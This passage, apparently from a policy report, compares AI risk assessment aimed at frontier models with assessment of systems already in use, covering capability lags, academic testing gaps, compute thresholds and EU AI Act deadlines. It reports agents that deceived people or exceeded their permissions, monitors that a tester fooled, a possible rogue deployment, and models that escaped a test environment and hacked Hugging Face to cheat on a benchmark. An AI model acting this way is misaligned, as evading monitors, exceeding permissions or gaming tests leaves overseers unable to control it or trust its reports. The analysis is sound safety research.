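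Outsiders can use many publicly available models to find large numbers of flaws, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* notes that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos-class models were finding. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that lets qualified security professionals use its strongest models with fewer blocks. By then GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for six weeks, so defenders who qualified only in October no longer had a head start in finding flaws, though they were still ahead in building and testing attacks.

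### Theft, copying and faster attackers

If someone stole a model's weights, defenders would lose their buffer that day. Secrecy about the model does not protect against this. Only good security at the laboratory and defences already in place would help.

Distillation is a slower route. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an unauthorised distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to the suggestion, and nobody has proved it. The measured lags already include the effect of any distillation that took place, so distillation would shorten future buffers only if developers got better at it or did more of it. Restricted release makes distillation harder because fewer people can collect the model's answers.

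The objection that attackers adopt new tools faster than hospitals do is harder to answer. In August, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A hospital, by contrast, has to test a fix before installing it on a machine that keeps a patient alive.

Suppliers can help hospitals by shipping fixes that install automatically, and governments can help by paying for shared security teams. Tested backups limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Toner's suggestions for cyber defence include direct support for the operators of critical infrastructure and plans for recovery after a major attack. These measures take years to build, so a four-month buffer mainly helps organisations that had started on them before it began.

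### Knowing that the clock has started

A head start helps only the defenders who know about it, and the public heard of Mythos Preview several weeks after Anthropic's partners began using it. A head start could also end without defenders noticing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models that they had not shown anyone.

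Announcements in 2026 were fairly prompt by comparison. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In July, AISI described the cyber lag it had measured as time for defenders to prepare.

General warnings may not change much, however, because most organisations wait for a specific one. In 2025, Qualys' customers had fixed 12% of instances of flaws before CISA listed them as under attack, and about 65% a month after the listing. Some of that increase came from having an extra month, and many flaws had no fix until shortly before they were listed. Even so, a dated notice that names the flaw gives a hospital's technicians something to schedule, which a general warning that AI will soon be better at hacking does not. Evaluators who see a new ability in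 an AI model could publish something closer to CISA's notices, with the date they first saw it, the kinds of system it threatens and the month by which they expect downloadable models to have it.

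## What researchers, evaluators and laws track today

Most oversight of AI focuses on new models. Evaluators test the strongest ones around the time of their release, and the first laws on AI models apply to those that took the most computation to train. Laws on particular uses of AI could cover systems already in use, but the EU's law will exempt most private-sector systems that reach the market before it applies. There are many academic studies, but the typical one tests a model well behind the frontier and omits the details that would show whether anyone uses AI the way the study did.

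### The models in academic papers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the AI models tested in academic papers lag behind the frontier. They searched an open research index for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. From 112,303 records, they kept 18,574 papers that test a named model on an applied task in fields like medicine, law, education and coding. A language model extracted the details, and two people checked a sample of its work. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the strongest model tested with that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test.

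Among the 12,668 papers that allowed the comparison, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier. That gap equals nine months of progress at the frontier's pace since September 2024, or 21 months at the slower pace before then. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model itself. The median gap ranged from 3 points in scientific reasoning to almost 13 in education.

The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text say when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, and then tried other delays:

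| Date of the test | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 points |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers with a scored model) | 3.52 points |

The last row suggests that researchers choose better models than the headline figure implies, and that publication then takes more than 180 days. But authors who record the date may also be more careful about which model they test. The first row matters more to readers because it shows roughly how far the tested model is behind the frontier on the day a paper comes out.

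The gap grows by about 4 points a year, or 12 points over three years. Faster progress at the frontier accounts for up to 8 of those points, because if researchers had always tested models one year behind the frontier, the gap would have grown from 6 points to 14 when progress sped up. Slower research probably explains some of the rest, at least in medicine. A separate preprint by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which Gringras and Salahshoor discuss, found that the time from a model's release to a study's publication was also growing in medical papers.

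| Year of publication | Most common model | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (713 papers) | GPT-4 (581) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (1,354) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (894) |
| 2025 | GPT-4o (1,199) | GPT-4 (1,148) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-4o (258) | GPT-4 (206) |

The table counts only the strongest model in each paper. GPT-4o was almost two years old by early 2026, and GPT-4 was three.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%, with an interval from 47 to 58%) also state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested, and the odds of this rise by 23% with each year of publication. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake a finding about a cheap model from 2024 for one about AI in 2026. The error can go either way, since Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive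 ones.

### Age, model tier and settings

A study can trail the frontier because its model is old, because the researchers chose a weaker model from the same family, or because they left useful features off. Gringras and Salahshoor measured these causes separately and did not combine them into one score.

The simplest problem is that the tested model can be out of date by the time a study appears. A team that tests the best model available in January and publishes in December describes a system that several newer ones have overtaken. Publishing faster would help, as would repeating the test on a current model just before publication.

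An example of choosing a weaker tier is testing GPT-4o mini when the full GPT-4o was available. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model of the same family had come out within 90 days of the one tested, and the median difference was 12.63 points. That median is sensitive to the 90-day cutoff because almost two-thirds of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when they could have used GPT-4, and the database dates those two models exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day cuts the median to 8.54 points. Stronger models usually cost more, so research grants that pay for model access might reduce this part of the gap, although nobody has measured how much of it comes from cost.

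Settings include whether reasoning is on and whether the model can use tools such as web search. Only 21% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode report whether it was on, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied. Settings can change results a great deal. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine successive downgrades would cut a coding benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The total is only a rough indication, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

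Unreported settings are the easiest problem to fix. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, but a methods section can cover its core in about two sentences that state the exact model version, the kind of AI the conclusion is about, and whether reasoning was on.

### Whether the papers describe what people use

A study of an older model could still be useful if many people use that model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default until August 2025, so a test of it that spring covered the model most of the app's users had. Free chatbots can also be further behind the frontier than the model tested in the median paper, as GPT-5.5 Instant was at its release.

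By the time a paper is published, however, the models it tested seldom still match those in use. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default for everyone at once, but papers about it kept appearing for months. On the OpenRouter marketplace, where the average version in use is about four months old, most of the models in these papers had lost nearly all their share by publication. A typical test also omits what surrounds the model in a real product, such as search, stored documents and the deployer's instructions.

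Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare the papers with affordable models as well as with the frontier. For each date, they would have used the best model that cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic one, but they did not run the comparison because they lacked past prices. Prices would have shown only which models researchers and companies could afford, not which ones they used.

Studies of AI in actual use would be more informative about the installed base, but they are rare. In a review cited by the audit, Chen and colleagues found that only 19 of 4,609 medical papers were randomised trials that followed patients or clinicians forward in time. Most of this literature therefore describes neither the frontier nor the installed base, unless a paper tests a popular default while people are still using it.

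### Testing around the release date

Specialist evaluators watch the frontier much more closely than systems that lag behind it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The most recent of these three is from June 2025, more than a year before open-weight models matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws.

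Even these reports reach the public late. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. The delay was longer for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July but reached the public on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The frontier would normally have advanced by about four points on the ECI in that time. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

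Early access still helps the developer, which can act on a warning before release. Outsiders benefit less, because they can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard about.

### Agents inside four companies

Testing a model at release also misses the period when only the developer's staff use it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to cover this period. In February and March 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

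METR mainly examined whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

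Evidence about agents' motives came mostly from incidents and from how companies train their models. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model to test the safeguards. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors in the same way, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

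METR now prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals, and it carried out a second exercise from August to October. This fits the risk better than a test at release, since an agent with access to a company's internal systems can do damage whether or not customers can buy it. Participation is voluntary, though, and companies can remove confidential material from the published report. Anthropic said its redactions in October were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

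### Older, cheaper and modified models

Developers test their weaker models much less thoroughly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes common practice among members of that industry body. The most demanding tests simulate large parts of an attack, for example by having novices carry out laboratory steps with and without the model's help. For a model below the frontier, a *relative capability assessment* is usually enough. The developer runs standard benchmarks and checks that the new model scores below one the developer has already judged safe. If the older model was safe only because of its safeguards, the new model needs similar ones.

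This method is sensible for weapons and serious cyberattacks, where the danger depends mainly on ability. It works less well for mistakes and misbehaviour, which it is not designed to measure. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, Google's cheap Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than Gemini 4 Neon, and a benchmark score below Neon's would not have revealed this.

Some outside evaluators also test models that aren't at the frontier. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI have all tested leading open-weight models soon after release, and Gray Swan's tracker includes cheap closed models. But no public programme seems to regularly re-test the safety of model versions that are a year or more old. An old model's risk can change even if its weights don't, because new tools and prompting methods can make it more capable and attackers can publish new jailbreaks.

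Modified copies of open-weight models get the least attention. A test of the original model does not show how a copy behaves after someone has compressed it or removed its refusal training. Evaluators could test the most downloaded copies, though not every copy.

### What incident records leave out

Records of failures could show whether old systems cause more harm than new ones. METR has collected incidents involving AI agents and rated each for how deceptive the agent was and how far it exceeded its authority. The incidents come from developers' published safety reports, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. These sources all concentrate on recent models from a few laboratories, so the collection provides little evidence about older systems still in use, such as a parking office's chatbot.

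The public AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of organisations but relies mostly on news reports. Journalists tend to name the company or product involved but seldom the exact model version, which even the deployer may not know.

Incident rates for old and new versions would be easy to compare with data on versions and usage. If versions more than a year old accounted for 10% of use but 30% of incidents, their incident rate would be almost four times that of newer versions. Usage shares by version are available for one marketplace, but nobody publishes the matching shares of incidents. The comparison would also need adjusting for stakes, because old systems may do riskier work.

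Interest in AI incidents has grown since July 2026, when OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both laws cover severe incidents at the developers of very large models, so neither requires a hospital to report a failed sepsis alarm.

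### Laws triggered by training compute

Some laws cover AI systems based on how many computing operations were used to train the model, and others based on what the system is for.

| Rule | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Apply to new models since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |
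| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, for large developers | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Use in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits, or in regulated products | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The state laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration has set out to override state regulation of AI.

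Compute is a practical trigger for regulation because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure without an agreed measure of danger. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains that developers above the EU's threshold must notify the Commission and ensure that the model is safe and secure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which makes it one of the few laws that address frontier models that have not been released.

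Rules based on compute cover few modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

### How a fixed threshold ages

A given ability takes less compute to reproduce every year, so it eventually slips below any fixed threshold. If the first model with the ability took *C* operations, the threshold is *T*, and efficiency improves by a factor *e* each year, this takes

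*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*e*) years

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer could match it about eight months later without crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, which outscored GPT-4 in December 2024, took under 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. At the same rate of efficiency gains, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations to train would drop below the threshold after just over two years.

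Kimi K2.5 is a similar case nearer the frontier. It nearly matched GPT-5 with roughly one-eleventh of the compute, so it would have used more than 10²⁵ operations only if GPT-5 had used more than 1.1 × 10²⁶.

The leading laboratories keep using more compute, so their new models stay above the compute threshold. Developers that release downloadable models with similar abilities several months later often use much less compute, so they can remain below it. A fixed threshold therefore identifies the richest developers fairly well, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger.

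Legislators anticipated some of this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, leaves that second power in place. In California, a state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Lowering a threshold to keep up with efficiency would bring in many more developers every year, including some whose models pose little risk. Raising it to keep pace with the largest training runs would exempt more capable models. A single threshold cannot track both the frontier and a particular ability for long, so a regulator has to choose between them.

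### Rules for uses, and the systems already on the market

A rule that depends on use can apply to a three-year-old model as easily as to a new one. New York City's hiring law and the US federal rules for high-impact AI work this way. So do the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which will require risk management, documentation and human oversight, but the 2026 amendments postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates for most of the milestones:

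| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems from before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
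| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 111 of the EU AI Act covers systems already on the market. A high-risk system released before the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Act's prohibitions apply to all systems, whenever they were released.

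The exemption covers designs as well as individual copies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that one lawful sale before the deadline lets the supplier keep selling the unchanged system afterwards. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell it to new employers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the arrangement "a loophole", according to the website Agent Liability EU.

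Two reasons to exempt older systems are that their buyers chose them under the old rules and that a supplier may no longer have the records a full assessment requires. But a significant change would end the exemption, which gives suppliers a reason to avoid improving their products.

How long a tool keeps the exemption may depend on whether its model is closed or downloaded. Developers retire closed models a median of 16 months after release, so a tool built on one must soon switch to a newer model. Article 111 does not specify whether this switch counts as a significant change of design. If it does, most tools on closed models will lose their exemption within a couple of years. A tool on a downloaded model can keep using that model indefinitely, so the exemption would last longest for the systems most likely to be out of date.

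Public bodies in the EU have a fixed deadline for complying with the high-risk rules. An office that bought a benefit-screening tool in December 2024 could use it for more than five and a half years before the rules applied to it, unless someone redesigned it first.

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. This transition could matter less than its length suggests. On the median schedule, a developer would retire a closed model released in July 2025 in about November 2026, nine months before the deadline. Downloaded copies of open models will still be running, but the duties fall on the developer, which cannot update those copies.

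The EU gave much less time for marking AI-generated images, sound and text. Providers of existing systems had four months, until 2 December 2026. Legislators can get a safeguard into systems already in use this quickly when providers can install it centrally.

### Whom the White House framework leaves out

The US government's main arrangement for testing new models is voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that national security agencies could get early access to the most cyber-capable systems but would have no authority to approve or block a release. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) describes the framework as a way to test the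 hacking abilities of advanced American models.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that month, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework exempts lower-cost open models. The exemption alone may not matter much, because an American open-weight model that trails the frontier rarely has an ability the government hasn't already seen in a closed one. The larger omission is the leading Chinese open-weight models, because a framework for American developers doesn't give the government an early look at them. CAISI can test those models only when their developers make them available, usually at release. The framework also leaves out everything already in use, because the government requests previews only of new models.

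Outsiders cannot check the exact limits because the White House had still not published the framework's text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text released, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview given to large companies. A small developer therefore can't easily prepare for the tests, or tell whether a planned model would qualify for review.

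## Whether risk assessment should follow the frontier or the installed base

Which systems to study depends on the harm. For deliberate misuse, the most dangerous model is often a fairly capable one with weak safeguards, rather than the best or the average model. An assessor with a limited budget should test frontier models to learn what is coming, but reserve a good part of the money for checking systems already in use, which cause most everyday failures.

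### The case for starting at the frontier

New abilities usually appear first in the most capable models, and even the developers can't fully predict them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases its case for special rules largely on this problem. Average performance improves smoothly as developers use more computation, but particular skills can improve suddenly. A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all.

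A single model with a dangerous skill could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not prevent it, because the most likely culprits are criminals and hostile states, which ignore such rules. Regulators can instead watch the few companies able to build such a model, since training a leading one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues thought that others commonly reproduced a new result within one to two years, which would leave regulators time to act on a warning.

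The first claim has held up well for hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview had the new skills months before any downloadable model, but it is weaker elsewhere. Researchers once used a specialised drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules, and it generated over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. An assessor who tests only general-purpose models would miss such narrow systems, which Anderljung and colleagues exclude from their definition of frontier AI and suggest regulating separately.

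Better software can also make an older model outperform a newer one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared results on real programming problems with and without elaborate software that helps a model plan its work and use tools. In late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The strongest new model with only basic software usually did worse than the previous generation's best agent, though the difference had shrunk by AISI's most recent tests. Anderljung and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever important new information about its abilities emerges after its release.

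In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper recalled that in late 2024 "frontier AI" usually meant a few closed models from companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An assessor who wants to know when models with dangerous abilities become available to download now also has to follow at least four Chinese developers. A dozen companies are still few enough to follow, but American and European regulators have little power over several of them.

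A typical frontier record provides about seven months of warning, less than the one to two years it appeared to provide in 2023. The warning can also disappear altogether. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and shared the weights only with approved researchers, but within a week people had posted them on public websites.

Risk assessment can start at the frontier and still cover systems already in use. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to be one part of a wider set of policies, and they also called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems.

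### The case for starting with systems in use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people use it. A new ability affects society only after companies have built products around it and organisations have changed how they work, and each step offers a chance to prevent harm.

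New AI methods spread slowly in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern chatbots.

Failures in such settings can be mundane. Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan's hospital, had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helped it identify sepsis in old records but was useless as a warning, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it. No test of a frontier model would have found this mistake. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, makes the broader point that many deployed systems don't do what their sellers promise,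 while debates about AI policy tend to assume that they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that testing a model alone can show how much misuse it allows. A phishing campaign consists of steps like reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email. Each step is harmless in itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

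Critics think adoption will be faster than this picture suggests. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects the profit motive and rivalry between the United States and China to overcome many of the obstacles. The LessWrong forum post *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about benchmarks and slow diffusion, but argues that they still understate how much AI could change human life.

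*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes access to a tool from use of it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

More recent figures partly support both sides. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day. US hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly, but mostly for writing notes. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably count this use as routine, although a note with the wrong dose can hurt a patient. AISI also found that people increasingly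 trust agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets.

Faster adoption would undermine the forecast of gradual change but strengthen the case for monitoring deployed systems, because more of them would be doing important work before anyone had checked them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to lose out in the market for some kinds of carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, Uber sold its unit and Cruise had to wind down after safety failures, while the more cautious Waymo leads. They admit that market pressure hasn't worked for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. Hiring and benefit-screening tools are more like social media in this respect, since rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

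Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, narrows the disagreement over misuse. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. They estimate that publicly available abilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, and they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who sees AI's unpredictable new abilities as grounds for limiting what companies may release.

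Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, still reject lasting control over who may have powerful models. They note that automated bug-finding tools have outperformed people for years without any restrictions, and that defenders made good use of them. That is encouraging, although Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that years of testing had missed.

An incident in July 2026 fits their account less well. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal benchmark. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest public model, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that a day earlier OpenAI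 had described a separate case, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

An assessor who studied only the systems that customers had adopted would have missed the unreleased model. That is true even if an internal test counts as a kind of use and the remedy is a better-sealed test environment, which is the sort of external control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

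Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. As of August 2026, they doubted that AI was close to doing so. *At a glance*, their list of essays, includes one from that month titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is based on two case studies. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled doesn't contradict this, since agents can speed up research without being able to direct it.

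### Capable models with weak safeguards

After GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's test tasks, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos offered a third answer, saying that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," The Next Web reports.

His point is easy to see if one multiplies the chance that a model can carry out an attack by the chance that its safeguards let the attempt through. All the numbers in this table are invented:

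| Model | Able to complete the attack | Attempts that get past the safeguards | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Open-weight model some months behind | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Old model still in use | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The model in the middle row is 33 times as useful to an attacker as the frontier model. The frontier model would be more dangerous only if its safeguards let through more than a third of attempts.

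The 100% figure for open-weight models is realistic, because a determined attacker can remove their safeguards. The figure for closed models varies widely. AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and it found weaknesses in every system it tested. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work for many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model can therefore be about as vulnerable as an open one until its developer fixes the weaknesses.

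This approach has limits. Safeguards make no difference if the model lacks the ability, as Kimi K3 did for the most powerful browser attacks. An estimate of a safeguard's strength can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak. The 1% in the first row assumes that the safeguards can recognise an attack. They might let through most of an attack made up of innocent-looking steps, as in the phishing example, and the most capable model would again be the most dangerous.

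Refusals are also irrelevant to accidents, such as a hospital alarm failing, because accidents don't result from a system agreeing to a harmful request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, analyses where a system operates and where the threat comes from, as well as which abilities make the harm possible. This approach fits accidents better, but an assessor has to examine each setting separately.

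### Expected harm by class of system

A common way to compare such different dangers is to estimate expected harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their definition of risk from an international safety standard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Adding up over classes of system gives:

expected harm per year = Σ (*N* × *p* × *s*)

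For each class, *N* is the number of systems in use, *p* is the yearly chance that one of them causes serious harm, and *s* is the size of that harm.

Suppose there are a million ordinary deployments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $10,000 harm. Together they cause $10 million of expected harm a year. One frontier model has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion harm, which comes to $100 million. These numbers are invented too, and the ranking depends on them:

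| Change to the example | Ordinary deployments | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100 million |
| Frontier chance falls to 1 in 20,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
| Ordinary chance rises to 1 in 50 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Number of ordinary deployments rises to 20 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Typical ordinary harm rises to $150,000 | $150 million | $100 million |
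| All three ordinary inputs rise by a factor of 2.5 | $156 million | $100 million |

A tenfold change in any one input is enough for a tie. An agency could measure the chance of ordinary harm fairly well by counting failures, but it can't do this for catastrophes that haven't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy, arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude and have no solid basis.

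The example shows why their objection matters. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the frontier model's chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but gives a 10% weight to a pessimistic estimate of 1 in 100. The average is just over 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is still about $100 million, and almost all of it comes from the estimate the analyst considers unlikely. That is a good reason to distrust the total, but leaving the frontier out of the sum treats its chance of catastrophe as zero, which has no better basis. The formula is more useful for finding which inputs would change a decision and are therefore worth measuring.

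A short capability lag moves risk from the frontier into the installed base. Suppose the $100 billion harm is a deliberate attack, and attackers switch to an open-weight model as soon as one has the necessary ability. The next table divides the expected harm between the two in the first year after the ability appears. The last column assumes that an attack is ten times as likely once attackers have copies without safeguards.

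| Capability lag | From the frontier model | From open-weight copies, same chance of attack | From open-weight copies, ten times the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| 7 months | $58 million | $42 million | $417 million |
| 4 months | $33 million | $67 million | $667 million |

With a four-month lag, two-thirds of the first year's risk comes from copies in the installed base, even if the frontier model's safeguards had no effect. AISI put the lag for hacking at four to seven months, so the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones for hacking. The table does not account for how much defenders could reduce the later risk by using the delay well.

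The frontier model is still the one to test first in this example, because testing it is the only way to get early warning of the ability. But most of the protection has to work against other models.

The larger risk also isn't always the better place to spend money. In the original example, spending $1 million on the ordinary harm would save $3 million a year if it prevented 30% of that harm, while spending it on the frontier risk would save $2 million if it reduced that risk by only 2%. Estimates of how much a measure helps are often as uncertain as estimates of the risk, but assessors can at least learn from results when failures are common.

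### Which systems matter for which harm

| Harm | Systems to study |
|---|---|
| One catastrophic act of misuse | The most capable models that an attacker can use without being stopped |
| Many small failures | Ordinary systems, weighted by what is at stake |
| Failure of one model that many organisations share | The most widely used models, whatever their ability |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | Internal models, including unreleased ones, and the access they have |

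When the risk is a single catastrophic act of misuse, tests of frontier models show what is possible. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 34% succeeded with AI.

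Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker with a protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. An assessment of misuse should therefore cover these barriers as well as the models.

Small failures require a different kind of study, because the model is only part of the cause. The assessor has to look at the task, the people it affects and what staff do with the answers. Broad labels such as "insurance" or "public benefits" are a poor guide to risk because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the same office may use AI to decide claims and to read scanned text, and these tasks can differ more in risk than two industries do.

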